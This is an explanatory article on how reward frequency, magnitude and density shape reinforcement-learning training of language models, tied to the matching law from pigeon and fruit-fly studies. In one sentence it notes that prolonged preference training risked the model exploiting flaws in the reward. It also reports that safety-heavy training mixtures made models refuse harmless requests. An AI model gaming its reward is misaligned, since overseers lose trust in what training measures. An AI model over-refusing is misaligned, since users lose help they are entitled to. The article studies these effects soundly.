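# How reward frequency and density decide which goals dominate a trained policy

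## How rewards change a policy, and what frequency and density mean

In reinforcement learning, a rule or another model gives a program's behavior a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. AI companies use this method to make language models better at solving mathematics problems, calling software tools, following a required format and refusing dangerous requests. A single training run often combines several of these objectives, each with its own reward, and some rewards arrive far more often than others.

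*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small run of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University. The run trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and the model wrote eight answers to each. Each answer received a format reward of 1 if it enclosed its reasoning in the required pair of markers and 0 if it did not. Answers to harmful prompts also received a safety reward between 0 and 1, which was higher the more harmless an automatic moderation system rated the answer. Refusing was the easiest way to earn it. Answers to harmless prompts received a helpfulness reward instead. In one version of the run, a tenth of the prompts were harmful, so each pass through the data gave the model 16,000 chances at the format reward and 1,600 at the safety reward.

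Larger training runs are uneven too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 66,000 questions about helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness for the general-purpose part of its training data. The rewards for these questions were used only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A developer would presumably give up some tidy formatting to make refusals reliable. Which will shape the finished model more, the formatting or the refusals?

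### From a reward to an update

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model the network itself is the rule: given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An episode is one complete attempt, such as one answer to one prompt or one game from start to finish. Training aims to raise the expected return, meaning the total reward that the policy collects in an average episode. For a prompt x and an answer y that the policy π writes, with θ standing for the network's adjustable numbers, the aim is to maximize

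J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ].

The difficulty is that the reward may be a bare yes or no from a checking program, which gives no hint of how to change the network. Policy-gradient methods get around this by changing the probability of the answer and leaving the reward as a plain multiplier. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the update from REINFORCE, an algorithm of 1992. For a whole answer it comes to

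∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the network that would make answer y more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than the average answer to that prompt. Subtracting the average makes the update much less noisy. It leaves the expected update unchanged, because shifting every answer's score by the same amount would push all the probabilities in the same direction, and they can't all rise or all fall when they must sum to one. The policy writes an answer, the algorithm compares its score with the average, and the answer becomes more likely in proportion to the advantage, or less likely if the advantage is negative.

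A stripped-down case shows where frequency enters. Suppose that dangerous requests make up a share f of the prompts, that the model refuses them with probability p, and that each refusal earns r. The expected reward from refusing is f · r · p. If a single number in the network, the log-odds of refusing, controls the behavior, the slope that training follows is

f · r · p(1 − p).

A reward twenty times as large on a twentieth of the prompts therefore gives the same average push. The last factor, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time and about 0.01 for a model that refuses once in a hundred. The same reward pushes the second model about 25 times less, because a policy can learn only from answers it writes and this one rarely writes a refusal.

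### Comparing answers within a group

To compute an advantage the algorithm needs an average to compare with, and older methods trained a second network to estimate it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, does without one. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a rollout group, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

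Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it often adds a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so it usually takes many more samples per prompt than its predecessors, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek sampled sixteen answers per prompt.

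Suppose the policy samples four answers to a dangerous request. One refuses and three comply, so the safety rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so the update shifts probability toward refusing. Now add a format reward of 1, which all four answers earn. The totals become 2, 1, 1 and 1. Each total and the mean rise by 1, so the advantages stay the same and the format reward has no effect on the update.

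If all four answers comply, each gets a safety reward of 0, and if all four refuse, each gets 1. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. Some developers remove such groups to save computation; Wang and colleagues list the language models OLMo 3 and Magistral among the examples. But once a model refuses a certain kind of request every time, removing these groups drops prompts of that kind from the update, and the safety reward no longer maintains the refusals.

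Dividing by the standard deviation matters just as much for rare rewards. If the rewards are 20, 0, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the refusal's advantage is still +1.73. In the stripped-down case, a developer could make up for a reward's rarity by making it larger. Under GRPO, this doesn't work when the rare reward is the only one that varies within the group. Size does matter when several rewards vary within the same group, because the largest then dominates the total. It also matters in versions that leave out the division, such as OLMo 3's.

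### Five quantities behind "how often"

Talk of frequent and rare rewards runs together several things that a developer can change separately.

Availability is how often the policy has a chance to earn a reward. In the Carnegie Mellon run, it could earn the format reward on every prompt and the safety reward on one prompt in ten. Reward frequency is how often the policy actually earns the reward, which depends on its current skill as well as on the data. Reward magnitude is the size of the reward each time.

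Step density is the share of steps in an episode that carry a reward. Many language-model runs score only the finished answer, so their density is as low as possible. GRPO then gives every token in the answer the same advantage, whether or not the token was useful. Other runs also score intermediate reasoning steps.

Active-group density is the share of rollout groups in which a reward differs between answers and so gives a learning signal. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, define the term and give a formula for yes-or-no rewards. If each answer earns the reward with probability p and a group has G answers, the chance that the group is active is

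1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With sixteen answers, a reward that the policy earns half the time is active in practically every group where it is available. A reward earned 1 percent of the time is active in about 15 percent of those groups, and one earned 0.1 percent of the time in 1.6 percent. The formula is symmetrical, so a reward earned 99 percent of the time is also active in only about 15 percent. Very hard rewards and nearly mastered ones therefore give little signal, which Zheng and colleagues try to correct with larger weights. Normalization already offsets some of this shortage, because a lone success among sixteen answers gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for each success when half the answers succeed.

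Two rewards can have the same average per episode and differ in all five respects. For example, an invented agent has episodes that last ten steps. It earns 0.05 for each correctly formatted step, and it now formats every step correctly. One episode in ten contains a dangerous request. Refusing the request earns 10 at the end of the episode, and the agent refuses half the time. Training uses groups of sixteen.

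| | Format reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average per episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Availability | every episode | 1 episode in 10 |
| Reward frequency | 10 times per episode | once in 20 episodes |
| Reward magnitude | 0.05 | 10 |
| Step density, where available | 10 steps in 10 | 1 step in 10 |
| Active-group density | 0 | about 10% |

The agent earns the format reward two hundred times as often as the safety reward, yet the whole learning signal comes from the safety reward. But if one step in twenty goes wrong, nearly every group becomes active for format, about ten times as many as for safety, while the format reward's average falls only from 0.5 to 0.475. A developer who watched only the average rewards would hardly notice the change.

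### Why frequency might not matter, and why it might

If training simply found the policy with the highest expected total reward, it wouldn't matter how that total was made up. When objectives arise on different prompts, each kind of prompt adds a separate term to the total, and frequency only sets that term's weight. A policy that can tell the prompts apart can maximize every term, so refusing dangerous requests is optimal whether they make up a tenth of the data or a ten-thousandth. When objectives compete over the same behavior, only the product of frequency and magnitude matters. A habit that gains 0.01 in every episode beats one that gains 5 in one episode per thousand, which averages 0.005 per episode.

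The Carnegie Mellon experiment is a modest test of this view. Kim and colleagues trained five separate models, with harmful prompts making up 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the data. If each model had reached the optimum and could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the five should have behaved much alike. Instead, models trained on a larger share of harmful prompts better resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and also refused more harmless requests. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon leveled off, the answers got shorter, and the model began refusing harmless questions too. The mixture had little effect on models that learned from fixed example answers without reinforcement learning, which suggests that the sensitivity has something to do with learning from rewards. But because the total was fixed at 2,000 prompts, every added harmful prompt replaced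 a harmless one, so we can't tell which of the two changes caused the differences in behavior.

Frequency could matter in three ways that the simple view leaves out.

Frequency matters most directly during learning, since real runs stop well short of the optimum. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using batches of 80 prompts to train a language model with 688 billion parameters. If one prompt in a hundred were a dangerous request, and batches were drawn at random, about 45 percent of batches would contain none. Updates from those batches would still change the network that produces refusals, with no safety reward to correct those changes.

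When two goals earn different rewards on only some training prompts, how often those prompts appear may also decide which goal the policy learns. For example, a model that refuses because a request is dangerous and a model that refuses because it contains an alarming word score equally well, unless some training prompts contain alarming words but are harmless. Kim and colleagues added such prompts, and unnecessary refusals fell while safety held up.

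The remaining way is through what the policy forgets later. When the A.X K2 team trained one capability at a time, the model often got worse at behaviors missing from that stage. The team gives no figures for this. It responded by training instruction following, human preferences and tool use together in every stage, and added safety only in the later ones. Training on an objective throughout can also cause problems. DeepSeek added its preference rewards late because longer training on them risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

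Psychologists who study reward frequency in animals distinguish two basic schedules of reinforcement. A ratio schedule delivers a reward after a certain number of responses, so an animal that responds faster earns more. An interval schedule rewards the first response after a certain time has passed, so extra responses before then earn nothing. According to the matching law, animals divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they obtain from each option. Most of the evidence for this law comes from interval schedules.

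## Pigeons choosing between two keys: the matching law

The matching law comes from an experiment with three pigeons at Harvard University. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), the psychologist Richard Herrnstein describes putting each bird in a chamber with two keys, red on the left and white on the right. A peck on either key could earn four seconds' access to grain. The birds weighed 80 percent of what they would have with unlimited food, so they were hungry enough to work.

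Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, in which waits varied unpredictably around a set average. When a wait ended, food became available on that key and stayed available until the bird next pecked there. The two schedules ran independently, so food could be available on one key, both or neither.

Herrnstein wanted to change how the food divided between the keys without changing the total. He chose average waits x and y, in minutes, that satisfied

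1/x + 1/y = 1/1.5.

Together the keys therefore always offered one reward every 1.5 minutes, or 40 an hour.

| Average wait on the two keys | Rewards per hour | Richer key's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 min and 3 min | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 2.25 min and 4.5 min | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% |
| 1.8 min and 9 min | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% |
| 1.5 min and no food | 40 and 0 | 100% |

Two of the birds completed all four divisions, and the third completed only the first two. Each session ended after 60 rewards, which took about an hour and a half, and each bird spent between 16 and 45 sessions on a pair of schedules before moving to the next. For most of the experiment, a changeover delay prevented any peck from earning food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys, so the bird had to peck the new key at least twice before it could eat.

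With schedules of 1.8 and 9 minutes, about 50 of every 60 rewards come from the richer key and 10 from the poorer one. If pecks divide as rewards do, 83 percent of them should land on the richer key. Herrnstein averaged the last five sessions under each pair of schedules and found that a bird's share of pecks never differed from its share of rewards by more than about 8 percentage points, with no regular pattern in the deviations. For this pair, that means the richer key received between roughly 75 and 91 percent of pecks.

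The close fit depended on the changeover delay. When Herrnstein removed it, two birds that got about 66 percent of their food from one key gave that key only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks. He thought that, without the delay, the first peck after a switch sometimes produced food immediately. This rewarded switching, and frequent switching makes the two shares of pecks more equal.

Reward frequency affected how the pigeons divided their pecks between two keys much more than it affected how fast animals responded on a single key. In earlier experiments with one key, animals responded only somewhat faster when food came more often. When the pigeons could choose between two keys, their rate of pecking on each key rose roughly in proportion to the food it gave.

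### The strict law and the generalized law

Write B₁ and B₂ for the responses an animal makes on two options, and R₁ and R₂ for the rewards it obtains from them. The strict matching law is

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

Rearranging the matching law gives R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, which means that the animal gets the same average reward per response on both options. The law concerns the rewards the animal obtains, which depend partly on its behavior, since it gets nothing from an option it never tries.

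Many animals depart from strict matching in regular ways, and in 1974 the psychologist William Baum proposed a looser form that allows for this:

log(B₁/B₂) = s · log(R₁/R₂) + log b.

This equation is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Its slope s is the sensitivity, which measures how strongly choice responds to a change in the reward ratio. The constant b is the bias, a preference for one option that doesn't depend on how often it is rewarded. For example, a pigeon might prefer the left side of the chamber or find one key easier to press. If b = 2, the ratio of left to right pecks is twice what it would be without bias, at every reward ratio. The strict law is the case where s and b both equal 1.

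In animals, the sensitivity s is typically about 0.8, and the equation accounts for at least 90 percent of the variation in choice, according to a summary in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (Taylor, Tevis and Morris, 2026). Sensitivity below 1 is called undermatching, and it gives the less rewarded key more than its share of pecks. If one key is rewarded five times as often as the other, an unbiased bird with a sensitivity of 0.8 gives the richer key 78 percent of its pecks instead of 83 percent. If one key is rewarded a hundred times as often, the poorer key gets about 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

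### Whether size makes up for rarity

Researchers extend the equation to reward magnitude, M, by adding a term with its own sensitivity:

log(B₁/B₂) = s_R · log(R₁/R₂) + s_M · log(M₁/M₂) + log b.

If the two sensitivities were equal, a reward that came a tenth as often would draw as many responses if it were ten times as large. If animals are less sensitive to size than to rate, the rarer reward would have to be larger still. With a sensitivity of 0.8 for rate and, for illustration, 0.5 for size, it would have to be about 40 times as large.

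Reward size affects choice, but it seems to do so less than reward rate. In *Concurrent Variable-Interval Variable-Ratio Schedules Can Provide Only Weak Evidence for Matching*, Ziriax and Silberberg (1984) produced the choice ratios they wanted in three pigeons by changing how long the grain stayed within reach. In 1973, João Claudio Todorov and J. W. Schneider each published experiments that varied size and rate together, and both found choice less sensitive to size.

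There is much less evidence on reward size than on reward rate. By 1990 researchers had run several hundred experiments on matching. A meta-analysis of reward size, *Testing the linearity and independence assumptions of the generalized matching law* (2011), drew on five studies that varied the size ratio over at least four levels and six that varied size and rate in combination. It tested the extended equation's assumptions that size acts through a power function and that its effect doesn't depend on the reward rate.

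For pigeons, a larger reward can make up for a less frequent one, but size probably affects their choices less than frequency does. This trade-off between size and frequency doesn't carry over to training, where it depends on the algorithm.

### Why fixed odds lead to exclusive choice

On an interval schedule, the longer a bird stays away from a key, the more likely it is that food is waiting there, so even a very poor key is worth an occasional visit. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* (2015) gives this as the reason matching is nearly optimal when both options run on interval schedules.

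A ratio schedule has no such feature. Suppose a peck has a 1 in 20 chance of producing food on one key and a 1 in 40 chance on the other. These odds stay the same however the bird divides its pecks, so the average food per peck can never be equal on the two keys. The matching equation then holds only if the bird pecks just one key, and a bird that shifts toward whichever key yields more food per peck will end up on the 1-in-20 key. Maximizing leads to the same choice, since a peck on the other key yields half as much food on average. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), notes that people and animals often choose the better option exclusively in such situations, and that this does not favor either theory.

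Training a language model is usually closer to the ratio schedule. A correct refusal earns the same reward whether the model last refused one prompt ago or a thousand prompts ago, and no reward builds up while the model does something else. The pigeons' division between a rich key and a poor one is therefore a misleading guide to how two objectives compete for the same behavior, because with fixed odds of reward the model may never act on the weaker objective.

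### Melioration against maximizing

Psychologists argued for decades about why animals match. In 1980 Herrnstein and his colleague William Vaughan proposed melioration, in which an animal compares how much reward each option currently yields per response, or per unit of time, and shifts toward the better one.

The 1.8-minute and 9-minute schedules show how this leads to matching. In a simplified case with no changeover delay, a bird pecks once a second and picks a key at random each time. If it divides its pecks equally, it gets food once in 55 pecks on the richer key and once in 271 on the poorer, so it shifts toward the richer key. Extra pecks there don't make food available sooner, so each one is now less likely to produce food. Meanwhile, food has longer to become available on the other key between visits. The shifting stops when both keys give food once in 91 pecks, with 83 percent of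 the pecks on the richer key.

Howard Rachlin, John Staddon and others held that animals instead settle on the division that brings the most reward overall, and that matching is a by-product. Herrnstein's original experiment couldn't distinguish between the two accounts, as the same imaginary bird illustrates. Its total food is also highest at exactly 83 percent, where it earns 39.6 rewards an hour. Dividing its pecks equally would barely reduce this, to 39.4.

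The accounts predict different behavior when one key runs on an interval schedule and the other on a ratio schedule. Suppose the same bird has an interval key with an average wait of 1.5 minutes and a ratio key that gives one reward per 60 pecks. It does best by making about 7 percent of its pecks on the interval key, just enough to collect the rewards that have become available, and this earns it 90 rewards an hour. At that split, however, the average peck on the interval key earns far more than a peck on the ratio key. A meliorating bird therefore keeps shifting pecks to the interval key until the average reward per peck is the same on both. It ends with about 66 percent of its pecks on the interval key and 60 rewards an hour, no more than it would have earned by pecking only the ratio key.

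The meliorating bird fails to maximize because it compares the average return from each key. To maximize, it would have to compare marginal returns, meaning what one more peck on each key adds to the total. Prelec (1982) argued that animals are insensitive to marginal returns, and that this counts against both the simple claim that they maximize food and the broader theories in which they maximize value. Defenders of maximizing replied, and Prelec (1983) answered that the problem remained even under a general model of utility, which doesn't assume that each extra reward is equally valuable.

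### The tests and the replies

Herrnstein and Gene Heyman ran the interval-and-ratio test on pigeons in 1979. The birds divided their choices between the keys in proportion to the rewards they got from each, and they pecked the interval key more than a reward-maximizing bird would have.

Ziriax and Silberberg objected that matching is weak evidence of how pigeons choose. They simulated the schedules with a wide range of choice ratios and found matching in most of that range, because the rewards adjusted to whatever choices were imposed. They also pushed three pigeons to different ratios by varying the amount of food, and these birds generally matched too. The objection is serious, but it doesn't explain why the birds in the 1979 study preferred the key even though this meant getting less food.

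Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (1983), offered a reason for that preference. A ratio key yields food only when the bird works, while an interval clock keeps running as the bird rests or preens. A bird that values leisure could favor the interval key and still maximize the combined value of food and rest. When the researchers removed most of the value of leisure, the birds leaned toward the ratio key, as maximizing predicts.

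Heyman and Herrnstein tried again in 1986 with a setup in which leisure should matter less. Both options delivered food by a clock, and a single peck switched between them. One clock ran all the time, and the other ran only while the bird was on that option. In one condition, a bird maximizing its food would spend no time on the option with the continuous clock, while a meliorating bird would spend nearly all its time there. Two pigeons started near the maximum, spending a quarter of their time or less on the continuous clock. Over several weeks they drifted toward the matching point, and their earnings fell almost steadily. By Herrnstein's account, matching reduced their food by more than a third, and across the whole experiment the pigeons earned less than they would have by choosing at random.

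Herrnstein also cites Alasdair Houston's finding that wild pied wagtails near Oxford, which face a similar problem, spend too much time on a food source they need to sample only occasionally.

In Vaughan's *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization* (1981), the way a pigeon divided its time between two keys during one four-minute period set the reward rates on both keys for the next. This let Vaughan control separately which key had the higher reward rate at the moment and which division of time produced more food overall. In one condition, shifting toward the key with the higher current rate led to more food overall, and in the other it led to less. In the second condition, the birds shifted toward that key and got less food as a result.

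Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, repeated Vaughan's procedure with four-minute periods and got similar results. When they shortened the periods to six seconds, the birds' choices fitted molecular maximizing instead of melioration. In molecular maximizing, an animal makes each response on whichever option is most likely to produce food at that moment. Simulated birds that followed this rule behaved like the real ones at both period lengths. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, later switched the conditions back and forth, which Vaughan had not done. Most of their pigeons shifted toward the option with the higher local rate of food each time, even when this got them less food overall, provided they could tell the two local rates apart.

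These results don't settle whether pigeons follow melioration or molecular maximizing, because both rules favor whatever is more rewarding now. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that pigeons find the division of choices that is best in the long run. With help, however, pigeons can find it. In another experiment, a light turned white whenever a pigeon's choices departed far enough from matching, and only then could a peck earn food. With this signal, the experimenters could push the birds away from matching with no apparent limit, and overall reward became the better predictor of choice. Pigeons may have more trouble detecting the long-run consequence of their choices than responding to it.

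Some researchers came to doubt that any experiment could settle whether pigeons match or maximize. *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) treats matching and maximizing as compatible descriptions. If delayed food is worth less to a pigeon than immediate food, choices that look wasteful over an hour may still maximize the food's discounted value. But a theory with enough freedom to adjust what counts as value can fit almost any choice. Herrnstein makes the same complaint about rational choice theory in general.

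### How far the law holds for people

People can make the same mistake as Vaughan's pigeons. Herrnstein, Vaughan and Drazen Prelec gave 17 volunteers two keys, each of which paid a few cents per press and then imposed a wait before the next press. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but each choice of key 1 also added 0.4 seconds to the wait on that trial and the next nine, or four seconds in total. Always pressing key 1 therefore meant waiting six seconds between trials, compared with four for always pressing key 2. After 100 practice trials, the volunteers had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. All but one chose key 1 most of the time, and a few chose it almost every time.

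Herrnstein's critics replied that the task was too complicated for people to show their ability to maximize. He answered that few everyday decisions are simpler. Both points have some force, since the penalty for choosing key 1 was real but spread thinly over later trials, so it was hard to trace to that choice. Herrnstein et al. (1993) then looked for the conditions under which people do maximize, and acknowledged that most of the evidence for melioration came from animals.

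The matching law describes human choices less reliably than animal choices. Taylor and colleagues recount that in early laboratory experiments, human choices varied more than those of animals and often failed to fit even the generalized equation. Human choices came closer to matching in later experiments that added cues ranking the schedules or delivered rewards more often. Taylor and colleagues conclude that reward rate at least partly determines human choice.

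Having something else to do may also affect how closely behavior follows the reward schedule. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* (2020) reports that college students in these experiments often respond in much the same way whatever the schedule, but that students given a second task responded more as expected from the schedule. The second task may have supplied a competing source of reward. Pigeons pecking a single key in a bare chamber are likewise less sensitive to reward rate than rats are, perhaps because they have so little else to do there.

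The kind of reward also matters. Taylor and colleagues watched four children with developmental disabilities divide their time between two halves of a playroom while a therapist changed sides every two minutes. At first the therapist offered generic praise and commentary, and the children showed no preference for the therapist's side. When the therapist offered each child's favorite kinds of play instead, three of the four began to follow the therapist's moves more closely.

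## A reinforcement-learning program on the pigeon's task: matching or maximizing

The policy-gradient update that trains language models can also train a simple program that chooses repeatedly between two options, as Herrnstein's pigeons did. The program may end up matching, or it may choose one option every time. The result depends on whether an option's reward per choice falls as the program chooses it more, and on how far back the update assigns credit for a reward.

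### The update is a covariance

Suppose the program chooses option A with probability p and option B with probability 1 − p. One adjustable number z, the log-odds of A, sets this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

This is the two-option case of the softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Let a be the average reward for choosing A and b the average reward for choosing B.

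REINFORCE multiplies each reward by the slope of the log-probability of the choice that earned it. That slope is 1 − p for A and −p for B. The program chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in z is proportional to

p · a · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · b · p = p(1 − p)(a − b).

The same expression is the covariance between choice and reward. Let c be 1 when the program chooses A and 0 when it chooses B, and let r be the reward. Then

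Cov(c, r) = E[c r] − E[c] E[r] = p a − p(p a + (1 − p) b) = p(1 − p)(a − b).

The preference for A therefore grows as long as choosing A earns more reward on average than choosing B. It stops changing only when p is 0 or 1, which is exclusive choice, or when the average rewards per choice, a and b, are equal, which is the matching law.

The program therefore ends up behaving as a meliorating pigeon would. It settles on the better option alone if the odds of reward are fixed, and on matching if both options run on interval schedules.

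Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proved a more general version for nervous systems. They assumed that connections between neurons change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, and showed that matching generally follows. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) reports the same result for actor-critic learning, in which one component chooses and another estimates the expected reward. That system matched even on schedules where matching was not optimal, although the loss of reward was often small. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved that any algorithm that seeks the highest average reward ends in matching if it ignores how its past choices affect the rewards available now.

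### What the program loses by matching

An example shows the size of the loss. Option V pays with probability 0.3 on every pick. Option I works like an interval schedule: on each trial, if it is empty, it re-arms with probability 0.1, and it then holds its reward until the program picks it. If the program picks I at random on a share q of trials, the chance that a pick of I finds a reward is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

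A program that very rarely picks I finds a reward there almost every time it does, while one that always picks I finds a reward on one trial in ten. The update stops changing the policy when picking I yields the same average reward as picking V, which happens when the probability of picking I is q = 0.26. The program then averages a reward of 0.300 per trial, the same as if it never picked I.

The best fixed mix picks I on only 9 percent of trials and yields an average reward of 0.323 per trial. Like the meliorating bird, the program picks I more often than this because it responds to average returns. At the best mix, a pick of I yields 0.55 on average, but an extra pick adds only 0.3 to the total, the same as a pick of V, because it leaves less reward for later picks of I.

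The update misses this drop in later rewards because it credits each reward only to the pick that earned it. Seung (2004) showed in *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* how a longer memory changes the result. His program keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of its recent choices, and credits each reward to all of them. When it happens to pick I more than usual for a while, the trace lets the lower rewards that follow count against those picks. A decay factor sets how quickly the trace fades. The results for options V and I are as follows.

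| Decay factor of the trace | Share of picks going to I | Reward per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current pick only) | 26% | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.310 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 0.321 |
| 1 (no fading) | 9% | 0.323 |

Matching and maximizing are the two ends of this range. A longer trace makes the update noisier because it also credits each reward to many choices that had nothing to do with it, and without any fading the noise grows without limit. Seung therefore regards matching as an approximation to maximizing that learns faster and works better when the schedule changes. In the example, a factor of 0.9, which gives most of the credit to the last ten or so picks, already recovers nearly all of the loss.

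A program that counted trials could do better than any random mix. If it chose I on every tenth trial and V otherwise, it would earn 0.335. Iigaya (2016) likewise notes in *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* that, for two interval schedules, the optimal behavior is a fixed sequence of choices and matching is only the best way to choose at random.

### A test in fruit flies

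Researchers can test the covariance account's prediction about brains by interfering with the reward signal. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) did so with fruit flies in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*. Each fly walked in a Y-shaped chamber and chose between two odors. If the chosen odor held a reward, a half-second pulse of red light activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. This let the fly earn hundreds of rewards without getting full. As with option I, once a reward became available, it remained until the fly collected it.

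Eighteen flies each made 240 choices, in three blocks with different reward probabilities. They divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards from each odor, with slight undermatching.

In the part of the fly brain that links odors to rewards, connections change when an odor signal coincides with a signal from dopamine neurons. The product of the two signals is a covariance only if the brain measures at least one of them relative to its average. When Rajagopalan and colleagues fitted several learning rules to each fly's choices, a rule that subtracted the expected reward predicted the choices better than one that used the raw reward (p = 0.0018).

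They then rewarded 26 other flies by activating the dopamine neurons directly, which bypassed any earlier calculation of expected reward. Matching largely disappeared. The flies' choices varied much less with the rewards, and the rule without subtraction fitted those choices better. In a simpler test, eight flies rewarded in this way showed no significant preference between an odor that became rewarding with probability 0.8 and one that did so with probability 0.2. The groups were small, but directly manipulating the neurons provides better evidence than a curve fit alone.

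Imperfect subtraction may also explain why animals undermatch. Loewenstein (2008) showed in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* that a model brain that subtracts slightly too little or too much of the average shifts toward choosing the options equally often. Consistent with this, the rule without subtraction tended to fit flies better the more they undermatched. Loewenstein cautions that other theories also predict undermatching.

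### Why language-model training usually ends in takeover

A language model's rewards usually resemble a ratio schedule, so the answer with the higher reward should take over during training, even if the difference is slight. A small difference affects how long this takes but not the final result.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to any number of answers, each with its own adjustable score. The log of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

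pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

where A is the advantage. Because each advantage counts in proportion to how often the answer occurs, a common answer can pull away from a rare one that is just as good.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20 percent of the time, a different correct answer 10 percent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Both correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. By the time the model is right 99 percent of the time, the formula gives about 92 percent for the answer that started ahead and 7 percent for the other. Their ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, although both earn the same reward. Further change is slow because the advantages shrink as the errors disappear.

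Real models do seem to lose variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how models trained on automatically checked answers often solve more problems than before on a single attempt, but fewer when given many attempts. This suggests that training strengthens some approaches at the expense of others that were occasionally useful, since both scores should rise if every good approach became more likely.

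An answer is not expected to take over if its reward falls as it becomes more common. A diversity bonus makes the reward fall this way, since it gives extra reward to answers that differ from the model's other answers. So does an opponent in a game who learns to counter a favorite move, or a developer who retrains the reward model to penalize an overused phrase. Some of these effects appear only in later episodes. An ordinary update credits a choice only with the reward that follows in the same episode, so across episodes it resembles the program with no trace. Such training may therefore settle where the options give equal reward, and collect less reward overall than it could.

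Sinha and colleagues deliberately made the reward fall in this way, dividing each answer's reward by the fraction of its rollout group that gave that answer. In a group of sixteen, the reward is multiplied by 16 for an answer that appears once and by 2 for one that appears eight times. With exact frequencies, two answers worth 0.7 and 0.3 would settle at 70 and 30 percent, because 0.7/0.7 = 0.3/0.3. This is matching again, with the same condition of equal reward per choice.

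On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the modified version reached all four, and its distance from the target distribution was about nine times smaller. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance was only 29 percent smaller. The method suits tasks with many good answers. It suits other tasks less well, because a model that matches will keep giving the answer worth 0.3 three times in ten even if that answer is poor.

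### What a penalty for leaving the starting model does

Many training runs also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the policy π writes, where π₀ is the starting model. A coefficient β sets its strength. The aim becomes to maximize

E[ r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

With two options, the slope of the KL divergence is p(1 − p)(z − z₀), where z₀ is the starting log-odds. The whole update is therefore proportional to

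p(1 − p) · [ (a − b) − β(z − z₀) ],

which is zero when z = z₀ + (a − b)/β. In terms of odds,

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) · exp( (a − b)/β ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for any number of answers. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

The penalty stops exclusive choice, but it seldom produces anything near matching. With rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, β = 0.1 and a starting policy that chooses both options equally often, the odds are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, compared with 7 to 3 under matching. At β = 0.04 they are about 22,000 to 1. Getting 7 to 3 would require a β of about 0.47. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that the policy that maximizes the objective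 has often lost variety, so a better optimizer will not prevent the loss.

Under the formula, the optimal policy still doesn't depend on how often a kind of prompt appears in the data, as long as the network can tell the prompts apart, but it does depend on how often the starting model gives each answer. If the starting model refuses a dangerous request once in a thousand times, then at β = 0.1 refusing must earn 0.69 more reward than complying for the trained model to be equally likely to do either.

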